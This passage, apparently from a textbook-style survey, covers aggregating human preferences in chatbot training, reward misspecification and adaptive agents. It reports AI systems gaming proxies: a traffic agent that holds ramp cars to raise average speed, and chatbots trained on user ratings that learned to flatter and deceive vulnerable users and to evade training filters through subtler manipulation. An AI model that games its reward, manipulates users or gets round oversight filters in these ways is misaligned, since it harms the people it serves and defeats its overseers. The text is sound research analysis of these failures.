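*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists known flaws that chatbot training inherits from the Borda count, including that it can fail to choose an option that beats every other in a direct contest. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's caution that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce an enormous range of answers and changes as developers collect more data. The theorem's assumption that pairs are sampled evenly is therefore an idealisation, and developers can affect the result by choosing which answers people compare.

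### How much pooling can lose

A comparison shows which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 per cent of users value other content at 0.05 and grant information at 0, while the remaining 20 per cent value grant information at 1 and other content at 0. Grant information has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.04 for other content, but loses 80 per cent of comparisons.

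More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average utility from pooled comparisons alone. Pooling does give the right ranking if the variation between raters is independent and follows the same pattern for every answer, and if a further mild condition holds. The grant example doesn't meet these conditions, because the variation is far greater for one answer than for the other.

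They also show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. Pooling is thus another way to put people's scores on a common scale, and it reduces the influence of strong feelings. That hurts the low-income students but could help when a few people hold extreme views.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how large the loss can be. It defines *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained chatbot's average utility. In the paper's model, raters sometimes choose the answer they like less, more often when their preference is slight. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and a number β sets how consistent raters are.

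Inconsistent answers can help, because they reveal that a preference is weak. At β = 10, the high-income students in the example would choose other content only 62 per cent of the time. Grant information would then be chosen in 50.2 per cent of all comparisons, just enough for training to favour it. At β = 20 it would be chosen in 41.5 per cent, and the chatbot would omit information worth five times as much on average.

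Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang prove that standard training can have a distortion of roughly β or more. Developers usually also penalise a chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β, or without limit, depending on which pairs raters compare. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains a chatbot so that its answers win at least half of the comparisons against any rival's. Its distortion is about β/2, the best any method can guarantee. In the example with three answers, this method would select the brisk one. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much average utility existing chatbots lose.

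### Keeping disagreement in the model

One remedy is for the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons in which half of the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. One version of the new model did so 32.1 per cent of the time when they used its average scores, but 13.4 per cent when they used the bottom 1 per cent of each range. That version picked the more helpful answer on 66.2 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

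The improvement came from using the low end of the range, which penalises answers that score badly by either standard. The test covered reward models only, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave.

Another remedy is to fit a separate reward model for each group of raters. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) infer the groups from the ratings by alternating between sorting raters into groups and refitting each group's model. They then train the chatbot to maximise the expected reward of the worst-off group, which is egalitarian welfare applied to groups. They report that this raised win rates by more than 16 per cent on average compared with ordinary training, and by over 33 per cent for minority groups, without making results worse for majorities.

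Maximising the minimum brings back the problem of comparing scores between groups. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged, because they depend only on differences between scores. But that group may then never have the lowest reward, so its scores would have no effect on training. Developers therefore need to justify a common zero point for the groups, which comparisons within each group can't supply.

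Separate reward models also let developers avoid some of the conflict. The helpline can't give the same call to two people, but a chatbot can give one user a patient answer without taking anything from a user who wants a brisk one. It would have to learn which kind each user wants, and a single pooled score can't provide that information.

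## What happens when the agent optimises the wrong measure

Even after people have agreed on a group's priorities, the agent trains on a proxy reward. A predictor that forecasts cost instead of health need ranks patients badly, but it only ranks them. A reinforcement learning agent also influences what happens next, so training can lead it towards situations where the measure is high and the outcome is poor.

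### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty proxy rewards into three kinds.

| Kind of error | What is wrong with the proxy | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | It includes everything that matters, but in the wrong proportions | Too small a penalty for acceleration, so cars emit more carbon |
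| Wrong concept | It uses a different quantity to capture the same idea | Average speed in place of average commute time |
| Wrong scope | It covers only some places or times | Speeds on highways only, so congestion moves to local streets |

They tested nine proxies in simulations of highway traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a video game. For each proxy they wrote down the intended objective, which they call the true reward. They trained agents on the proxy alone, then scored the policies on the true reward. To see whether more capable agents did better or worse, they repeated the training with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

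Six of the proxies were for traffic and the pandemic, where the agent's decisions affect many people.

| Setting | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did larger networks lower the intended objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed in place of commute time | Concept | Yes |
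| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | Weights | No |
| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost | Concept | Yes |

Wrong weights did harm in one case out of three, and the other errors did harm in every case. Six proxies are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a quantity with too little weight still affects the reward, while a missing one does not.

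In all four harmful cases, the intended objective dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. A designer who tried out small networks and extended the trend would not have seen this coming. (It is one reason why Pan and colleagues also built detectors for bad policies.)

Network size is only a rough measure of capability, so the experiments also varied how finely agents could control their actions and how long they trained. When cars could adjust their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the intended objective fell. In the video game, longer training on one proxy raised the intended objective at first and then lowered it.

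### Cars held on the ramp

The clearest failure happened where a ramp joins a highway. The agent controlled a few of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The proxy reward was average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The highway cars greatly outnumbered the ramp cars and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

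The mean speed of a group of cars can rise even when some of them stop. In a made-up example, 20 cars travel at 25 metres per second. If two of them stop on the ramp and the other 18 speed up to 30, the mean rises from 25 to 27.

Suppose the journey is 3 kilometres long. At 25 metres per second, every car takes 120 seconds. If the agent holds two cars for ten minutes and all the cars drive at 30 metres per second when moving, those two take 700 seconds each and the other 18 take 100, so the average is 160. A stopped car lowers the mean speed at any moment by the same amount however long it has been stopped, but each extra minute of waiting adds to its travel time.

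Commute time is a better measure, but minimising the average can still make some people wait a long time for the benefit of others. If the agent holds the two drivers for ten minutes, they lose 580 seconds each and each highway driver saves 20, so the average commute falls when there are more than 58 cars on the highway. A designer who objects to that needs to limit waiting times or use a welfare function that gives more weight to the longest commutes.

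### Whose objective is the true one?

In the pandemic simulation, the agent decides each day whether to raise, lower or keep the current level of restrictions, on a scale of five levels. The researchers based the simulated population on Austin, Texas. The proxy covers public health and the economy, and the intended objective also includes political cost.

The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one and kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules may cause unrest when people see few signs of infection.

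Many people would call that a good pandemic policy. The researchers chose the "true" reward, just as they chose the proxy, and the policy scores badly only because they included political cost in the true reward. A health ministry might leave political cost out on purpose.

In the insulin simulation, Pan and colleagues treat the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the position of a patient who can't afford much insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, so their treatment cost more overall, even after counting the emergency visits it avoided. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same simulator but makes health the true reward and cost the proxy.

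These experiments are therefore good evidence that training on one measure can make results on another much worse, but weaker evidence about which measure a community should prefer. This objection applies less to the highway case, since few people would defend leaving drivers on a ramp indefinitely.

### Why omitted outcomes can fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, offer a general argument about rewards that leave something out. They describe the world by a list of attributes and make four main assumptions:

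- People value every attribute, so more of any of them is better.
- The attributes share limited resources. Once all the resources are in use, raising one attribute means lowering another.
- The reward increases with each attribute it mentions and ignores the others.
- The agent continues until it can't increase the reward any further.

When the agent has finished optimising, every attribute omitted from the reward must be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could increase the reward by moving some of the resource behind that attribute to one the reward includes.

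Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the overall value is the sum of the four. Limited resources cap the sum of the squares of the four numbers at 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the reward counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. The starting values in the table are invented.

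| Stage | Ad revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Reward | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The overall value improves for a while before it falls below where it began. Early results would have looked like a success.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a minimum is not always disastrous. They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction eventually makes it impossible or undesirable. The second condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. If the helpline's reward left out people who share a phone, those people would lose their calls, but their contact would fall only to its level without calls. An agent that could also remove them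 from the programme could do more damage.

The assumption about shared resources matters just as much. In one version of the video game, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and the intended objective was the ordinary score. Larger networks did better on both, because a plane that survives longer also passes more checkpoints, which earn points. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, records a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

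One remedy in the paper is to revise the reward at regular intervals. At the start of the example, a unit of resource adds more value through ad revenue or engagement than through the other two attributes, so it makes sense to reward ad revenue and engagement. By the midway point, a unit adds the same value through any of the four, and the designer should stop the agent. This works only if the designer checks often enough to keep up with the agent's changes to the world, and the agent doesn't waste resources along the way. The designer also has to know the state of all four attributes, but community well-being may be missing from the reward because nobody can measure it.

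### Staying close to a policy that works

Average speed was a reasonable proxy in highway traffic as long as people drove normally, because faster traffic usually meant shorter commutes. That stopped being true when the agent did something that human drivers hardly ever do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy relative to a *reference policy*, such as a model of ordinary driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the intended objective across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. They count a policy trained on the proxy as reward hacking if it does worse on the intended objective than the reference policy.

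The definition leads to a guarantee:

improvement ≥ (G − √(1 − r²) × D) / r

The left side is the improvement in the intended objective over the reference policy, and G is the gain in proxy reward. Both are in standard deviations, measured under the reference policy. D is the square root of the chi-square divergence, which Hashimoto and colleagues also used. Here it compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there.

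Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the intended objective, and let D measure how far a new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy gains 0.5 on the proxy. If D is 0.6, the intended objective must improve by at least 0.175. If D is 1, the lower bound falls to −0.125, so the new policy could be worse than the reference policy. The agent therefore trains on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to D, and the penalty should be stronger when the correlation is weaker. To estimate D, a second network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's.

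The penalty that chatbot developers usually add compares only the two policies' choices of action in each situation. Small departures can add up. In the insulin simulation, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each decision looks almost the same by this measure, but the patient's glucose level can drift far outside the healthy range. Comparing the situations the two policies reach reveals the difference. (The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply.)

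The table gives scores on the intended objective, where higher is better. Each trained policy's score is the median of five training runs, and both penalties use the chi-square divergence.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with a penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
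| Proxy with a penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the intended objective | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone was far worse than leaving the reference policy in place. The penalty on situations and actions prevented this in all three simulations. In traffic and insulin treatment, it also closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the intended objective. In the pandemic simulation it closed only 11 per cent, and the best of the other penalties closed 21 per cent. A likely reason is that the pandemic proxy contains no information about political cost. Staying close to a sensible policy can limit the damage from that omission, but it can't supply the missing information.

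These figures also somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that scored best on the intended objective. A designer who could measure that objective well enough to choose the strength this way might not need a proxy.

The reference policy is the more serious limitation. The correlation covers only what that policy does, and the penalty discourages anything else. Suppose the helpline's staff had never called people who share a phone. Their records couldn't show what calling them achieves, and an agent trained to stay close to past practice would have a reason to keep neglecting them.

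### Preparing for the worst plausible objective

The penalty method trusts one proxy and discourages the agent from straying. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every objective that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. For each policy, they work out which of these objectives would give it the lowest score, and they train the agent to make that lowest score as high as possible. With the same symbols as before, the guaranteed improvement is

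r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D² − G²)

In the earlier example with D at 0.6, this comes to 0.20, slightly more than the 0.175 from the first formula. It is higher because the agent has to depart somewhat from the reference policy to gain anything on the proxy, and the new formula doesn't penalise that part of the departure.

A second version assumes that the intended objective is a weighted sum of known features, such as infections and the level of restrictions, with unknown weights that are never negative. This rules out some far-fetched objectives. The worst-case weights also show the designer which features the policy is most likely to sacrifice. The table compares the two versions in the traffic and pandemic simulations.

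| Objectives considered in the test | General version | Weighted-sum version |
|---|---|---|
| Any with the assumed correlation | Best worst-case score | Second best |
| Weighted sums of the proxy's features | Second best | Best worst-case score |
| Weighted sums that include features missing from the proxy | Almost no decline | Declines |

The last row resembles the pandemic problem, where the proxy leaves out political cost. The weighted-sum version loses its advantage in that row because it accounts only for features that someone had listed.

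Both versions beat the earlier penalty method on worst-case scores, which is expected because they are trained to improve those scores. Liu, Sun and Zheng describe their results on the intended objective only as competitive. Some of the benefit also comes from training the second network more thoroughly, since doing the same for the earlier method improved its worst-case scores too.

Liu, Sun and Zheng chose r by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case score. They used r = 0.3 for traffic and r = 0.7 for the pandemic. This avoids using the intended objective to tune the method, but it doesn't show that the real correlation is that high, and the guarantee no longer holds if it is lower.

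The method also depends on the reference policy. The correlation places no limit on how bad the intended objective could be in situations that the reference policy never reaches. The researchers left runs that included such situations out of their worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred.

### Repairing the reward from comparisons

Neither of these methods gives the agent any new information about what people want. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction to add to it:

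1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Record some runs by this agent and some by a reference policy.
3. Ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far, add it to the original proxy, and start again.

On the highway, the proxy scores the blocked ramp at 27 and normal merging at 25, but the person prefers normal merging. The correction could raise the score for merging or lower the one for blocking. The method favours lowering because it assumes that a faulty proxy usually gives too much reward to something bad. It also discourages changes wherever the proxy already agrees with the person. Both tendencies fade as answers accumulate, in case the assumption is wrong for a particular proxy.

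Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the repaired reward with one learned from scratch, other ways of correcting a proxy, and penalties like those of Laidlaw and colleagues. Averaged over three training runs, the repaired reward led to better policies than the reference policy in every simulation, and by the end of training none of the alternatives did better than the repaired reward.

| Simulation | After two repairs | If training on the final reward continues |
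|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Level with learning from scratch | As good or better |
| Pandemic | Ahead of every alternative | As good or better |
| Insulin | Ahead of every alternative | Eventually gets worse |

The insulin result suggests that the repaired reward still had faults, which the agent found once it trained for longer than it had during the repairs. A designer should therefore keep collecting comparisons until training ends.

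This repair method depends less on a good reference policy, because it uses the reference runs mainly for contrast. It succeeded in these tests even though the reference policies weren't good enough for any of the penalties to work well. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

The accompanying proof shows that if the comparisons contain no mistakes and some further conditions hold, then once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee is useful when the reference policy comes from expert doctors, but it ensures very little when the reference policy is random.

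The biggest gap is that a program, rather than people, generated the comparisons from the intended objective, with some random error. Real judges would have to compare whole runs, which last 192 steps in the pandemic simulation and 5,760 in the insulin simulation, and they might overlook an important moment.

When the agent's choices affect a group, the answers also depend on whom the designer asks. The simulated judge on the highway considers everyone's commute. In the invented example with 20 cars, blocking the ramp shortens the journey for 18 drivers. If each driver instead compared the two runs by their own travel time, 90 per cent of the answers would favour the blocked ramp, and the method would not correct the reward.

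## When people and the agent change each other's behaviour

Even a well-chosen reward can lead to poor results if people adjust to the agent. A tax that would work well if behaviour stayed the same may do badly when people work less or shift their income to avoid it. An agent can also change the behaviour that determines its reward. For example, an agent rewarded for clicks can change what people click on by choosing what they read.

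### Workers and a tax planner that learn together

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated economy in which the taxpayers and the planner who sets their taxes both learn by trial and error. In the basic version, four workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses. Builders earn between 10 and 30 coins per house, depending on their skill. The most skilled worker learned to buy materials and build, while the others mostly gathered and sold, although nobody had programmed them to specialise.

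Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the workers share the revenue equally. The planner can see prices and what each worker owns, but not how skilled they are.

A worker's reward at each step is the change in their utility:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

Here C is the number of coins the worker has, L is the total effort they have exerted so far, and η is 0.23. With this η, an extra coin is worth about 1.7 times as much to someone with 10 coins as to someone with 100.

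The planner's reward is the change in welfare, and Zheng and colleagues tried two welfare functions. The first is a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, with each weight proportional to 1/C, where C is the worker's number of coins. They call it utilitarian, but it favours the poor much more than a plain sum does. If utility were the number of coins, this weighted sum would be the p-mean with p = −1.

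The second is equality times productivity:

W = [1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini] × (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N)

N is the number of workers, and the Gini index measures how unequally they share the coins. The term in square brackets is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything.

Multiplying out the formula shows that it is a form of generalised Gini welfare. For four workers, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. An extra coin for the richest worker adds nothing, because the rise in inequality exactly cancels the rise in productivity. The formula also counts only coins, so the planner's reward doesn't account for how hard people work to earn them.

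### Training in stages

If everyone started learning at once, beginners would spend more effort than their earnings justified, pay tax on what little they made, and might learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the two sides in stages:

1. Workers learn in an economy without taxes, and the cost of effort rises gradually to its full level.
2. Taxes start with a maximum rate of 10 per cent, which also rises gradually. The planner's choices are almost random at first, so workers learn to respond to many different tax schedules.
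3. The planner begins to choose rates that increase its reward, and both sides go on adapting to each other.

To check the method, they first used it on a problem that economists had already solved. In a one-step economy, 100 workers each choose how much to work, and nobody's choice affects anyone else's. A formula published by the economist Emmanuel Saez in 2001 gives the best tax rate at each income:

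τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the average weight that the welfare function gives to people above that income, and a describes how incomes are spread there. The *elasticity*, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. The learned tax rates closely matched the formula's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant.

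In the four-worker world, where people trade and plan over several years, the learned taxes raised the weighted sum of utilities by 8 per cent and equality times productivity by 12 per cent compared with Saez's formula. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent.

The comparison was reasonably fair to the formula, because Zheng and colleagues tried many values for the elasticity and used the one that gave the highest welfare. That value was about 3, whereas a standard statistical estimate in the four-worker world was about 0.87. If G is 0.4 and a is 2, the formula sets a rate of 9 per cent at an elasticity of 3 and 26 per cent at 0.87.

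The mismatch arises partly because the formula assumes each person responds to tax independently. In the simulation, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins led the most skilled worker to buy fewer materials. Prices and sales then fell, so the two least skilled workers earned less, even though their incomes never reached that bracket.

### How the workers gamed the tax

On average, the planner set its highest tax rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on the brackets just below and just above that range. High earners learned to exploit this by earning a lot in some years and little in others.

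Suppose the rate is 10 per cent on the first 40 coins, 50 per cent on the next 120, and 10 per cent on anything above 160. Both workers in the table earn 320 coins over two years.

| Income in each year | Tax in year 1 | Tax in year 2 | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160, then 160 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| 40, then 280 | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The second worker pays less tax because fewer of their coins are taxed at the high middle-bracket rate. If rates never fell as income rose, earning unevenly could not reduce a worker's tax. Zheng and colleagues did not see workers game the tax this way under a schedule based on US federal income tax.

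The planner trained alongside workers who did this, so the gains of 8 and 12 per cent already allow for it. But the workers couldn't hide income or move to another country, and they all used the same neural network to pursue the same kind of utility. Zheng and colleagues say that their results aren't ready to guide real tax policy. They also claim that, because the workers adapt during training, their method avoids the economist Robert Lucas's objection that past data can't show how people will respond to a new policy. That holds for simulated workers, but a designer would still need evidence that real people adapt in the same way.

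Evidence from people is limited. In an earlier version of the work, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) reported that learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 per cent over the Saez tax in simulation. When paid online participants played the game, the learned taxes did better than the Saez tax on income-weighted welfare but only about as well on that trade-off, which means much of the simulated advantage did not carry over.

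### Simpler planners

In a later paper, *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced everything the planner could observe with a fixed list of ones, and its performance stayed the same. This suggests that the planner was more complicated than it needed to be and that a single tax schedule that ignored the state of the economy could do just as well, though they repeated the test only three times.

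They also compared planning methods in three other simulated worlds where people do badly if each pursues only their own interest. In two of them, a much simpler method matched or beat the one from *The AI Economist*. The simpler method mostly repeats the best option found so far and occasionally tries another at random.

Their own planner is a language model that uses a description of the world and a record of past choices and results to propose a new set of incentives. The simulated people learn to respond, and the result is added to the record for the next attempt. With two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, this method needed far fewer trials than the others, and its final performance was only slightly worse.

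More efficient search doesn't make the simulated people more realistic. Rawat lists reliance on accurate simulators among the main limits on what reinforcement learning has achieved in economics.

### Sharing a pool that people must refill

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, tested a learned rule on real players. (Their earlier work trained a rule to win votes, whereas this one trained a rule to raise what players earned.)

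Four players depend on a pool of 200 units. In each round a manager gives out units from the pool, and each player decides how many to return and keeps the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, but the pool can't exceed 200, and the game ends if it reaches zero. To keep the pool from shrinking, players must return about 71 per cent of what they receive. Each player earns more in the short run by returning nothing.

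The researchers compared the learned rule with a family of simple ones:

player's share = w × (R / 4) + (1 − w) × R × (player's last return / everyone's last returns)

R is the size of the pool. At w = 1 everyone gets an equal share, and at w = 0 shares are proportional to what each player returned. If the pool holds 100 units and the players last returned 30, 10, 10 and 0, the equal rule gives them 25 each and the proportional rule gives them 60, 20, 20 and 0. Under the proportional rule, the last player then has nothing to return, so they get nothing in any later round.

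As in their earlier work, Koster and colleagues trained the manager on virtual players that imitated real ones. Its reward was the simple sum of what these virtual players kept over the whole game. The researchers then recruited 640 people, in 160 groups, for games of 40 rounds. The players did not know the number of rounds in advance.

| Rule | Games that lasted with at least one player | Games that lasted with all four | Inequality of earnings (Gini) |
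|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Koster and colleagues report that total earnings under the learned rule were about 150 per cent higher than under the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules. Inequality was low under the equal rule mainly because the pool ran out and nobody earned much.

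The learned rule shared units more equally when the pool was full and favoured players who returned more when it was low. It cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Although the reward didn't include equality, keeping everyone in the game could increase the reward, because a player with no units can't help to refill the pool.

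Someone who cared about equality and looked at a single round would pick the equal rule, which emptied the pool in 95 per cent of games. A welfare function can rank the final results, but designers also need a model of how people respond so they can predict which results each rule will produce.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule that behaves much the same way. It uses the formula above but sets w to (R/200)²². With a full pool, everyone gets an equal share. At 190 units, w is about 0.32; at 180, it is about 0.10, and below that the rule is almost entirely proportional.

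In a second experiment, the simple rule produced about the same total earnings as the learned manager and distributed them more equally. The researchers then retrained the manager on data from these games. The retrained manager produced higher total earnings than the simple rule, but again with more inequality.

Players said they preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The instructions explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the aim of the learned rule, which may account for some of this preference.

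People might have learned to exploit the manager with experience, as the simulated workers did with the tax. In a final experiment, 80 groups played three consecutive games under either the retrained manager or the proportional rule. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the manager and fell under the proportional rule. All the players came from Britain or the United States, and none had more than three games to look for weaknesses.

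### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

The planners so far had rewards based on coins or units, which people could gain or lose but not misreport. Social media feeds usually use a less direct measure. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that the goal of keeping people entertained doesn't specify which post a program should show next. Platforms therefore rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent looking. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten such actions.

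In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order and answered questions about each one.

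The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

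One objection to audits that use automated accounts, described in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), is that a feed may simply reflect what its users have shown they like. Milli and colleagues could answer this objection because they asked real users. In Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, but the users Milli and colleagues asked said they wanted its political posts less.

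The audit captured each person's feed at one moment, so it can't show whether the ranking changed anyone permanently. An experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) gives better evidence. According to Nature Asia's summary, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X (formerly Twitter) to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that people who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable effect on which party people supported. But people who switched also began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after turning the ranking off, so even a chronological feed can carry the effects of earlier ranking.

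### Arguments that count as approval

Under an engagement reward, disagreement can count as interest. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their values in late 2024 and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings of values) to 1 (identical rankings), the average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the values that X's feed algorithm promoted.

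Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that fitted people's values. Replies were barely correlated with that fit (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it, argue with those too, and so train the feed to show them posts that provoke them.

Epstein and colleagues say future work must test whether this loop causes the pattern. They also had little data on replies, which made up 6.8 per cent of engagement. The study had 961 labelled actions by 149 people, which suggests only about 65 replies.

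Neither study shows that the ranking system planned to change its users. A system that only predicts the next click can change them by accident, but a reinforcement learning agent whose reward includes later clicks could earn more reward by changing them. Suppose a reader clicks on three posts a day when the feed is calm. An angry feed would get only two clicks on the first day, but the reader would get into the habit of arguing and click on five posts every day after that. An agent that maximises discounted clicks will choose the angry feed whenever the discount factor γ is above one third.

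A designer could remove this incentive by making the agent optimise only for near-term rewards, but the same change would make other agents worse. The helpline's agent, for example, has to count later rewards to account for the benefit of calling Ben before he stops listening.

### Asking people what they want to see

One proposed remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this on the roughly 20 posts they had collected per person. They scored each post 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the reader wanted more like it, and kept the top ten. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's.

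Most of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. This tie-breaking rule adds a goal that individual readers didn't ask for, so somebody has to decide that society wants it.

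The test also drew on only 20 posts per person, and Twitter had already picked about half of them for engagement. It measured reactions to single posts, so it couldn't show how people would change after months with the new ranking.

Platforms that sell advertising may resist any change that reduces the time people spend on them, though some evidence suggests the loss could be small. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using surveys in ranking can help keep users. They also cite an experiment on Twitter in which moving hostile posts down the feed didn't reduce liking or sharing.

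### A chatbot that picks its targets

A chatbot can write a different answer for every user, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained chatbots to earn good ratings from simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, they learned to recognise and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

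An average can easily hide this. Suppose that 98 of 100 users always get the same good answers, which they rate 8 and which bring each of them a benefit of 8. The other two are susceptible to flattery. Honest advice would bring each of them a benefit of 8, but they would rate it only 5. Flattery would bring each of them a benefit of 1, but they would rate it 10.

| | Honest with everyone | Flatters the two |
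|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 7.94 | 8.04 |
| Lowest rating | 5 | 8 |
| Mean benefit | 8.00 | 7.86 |
| Lowest benefit | 8 | 1 |

Switching from the mean to the minimum (egalitarian welfare) doesn't help if the developer applies it to ratings. Flattery raises the minimum even more than it raises the mean, because the two susceptible users appear to be the worst served until the chatbot flatters them. Any welfare function that rises with everyone's rating would also reward flattery. The minimum protects these users only if the developer can measure benefit in a way the chatbot can't influence.

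Williams and Carroll also considered adding more safety training and using another language model to filter out bad answers during training. These remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation. A filter is another measure that the chatbot can learn to satisfy. Because the users were simulated, the experiments can't show how often real people would be susceptible to manipulation.

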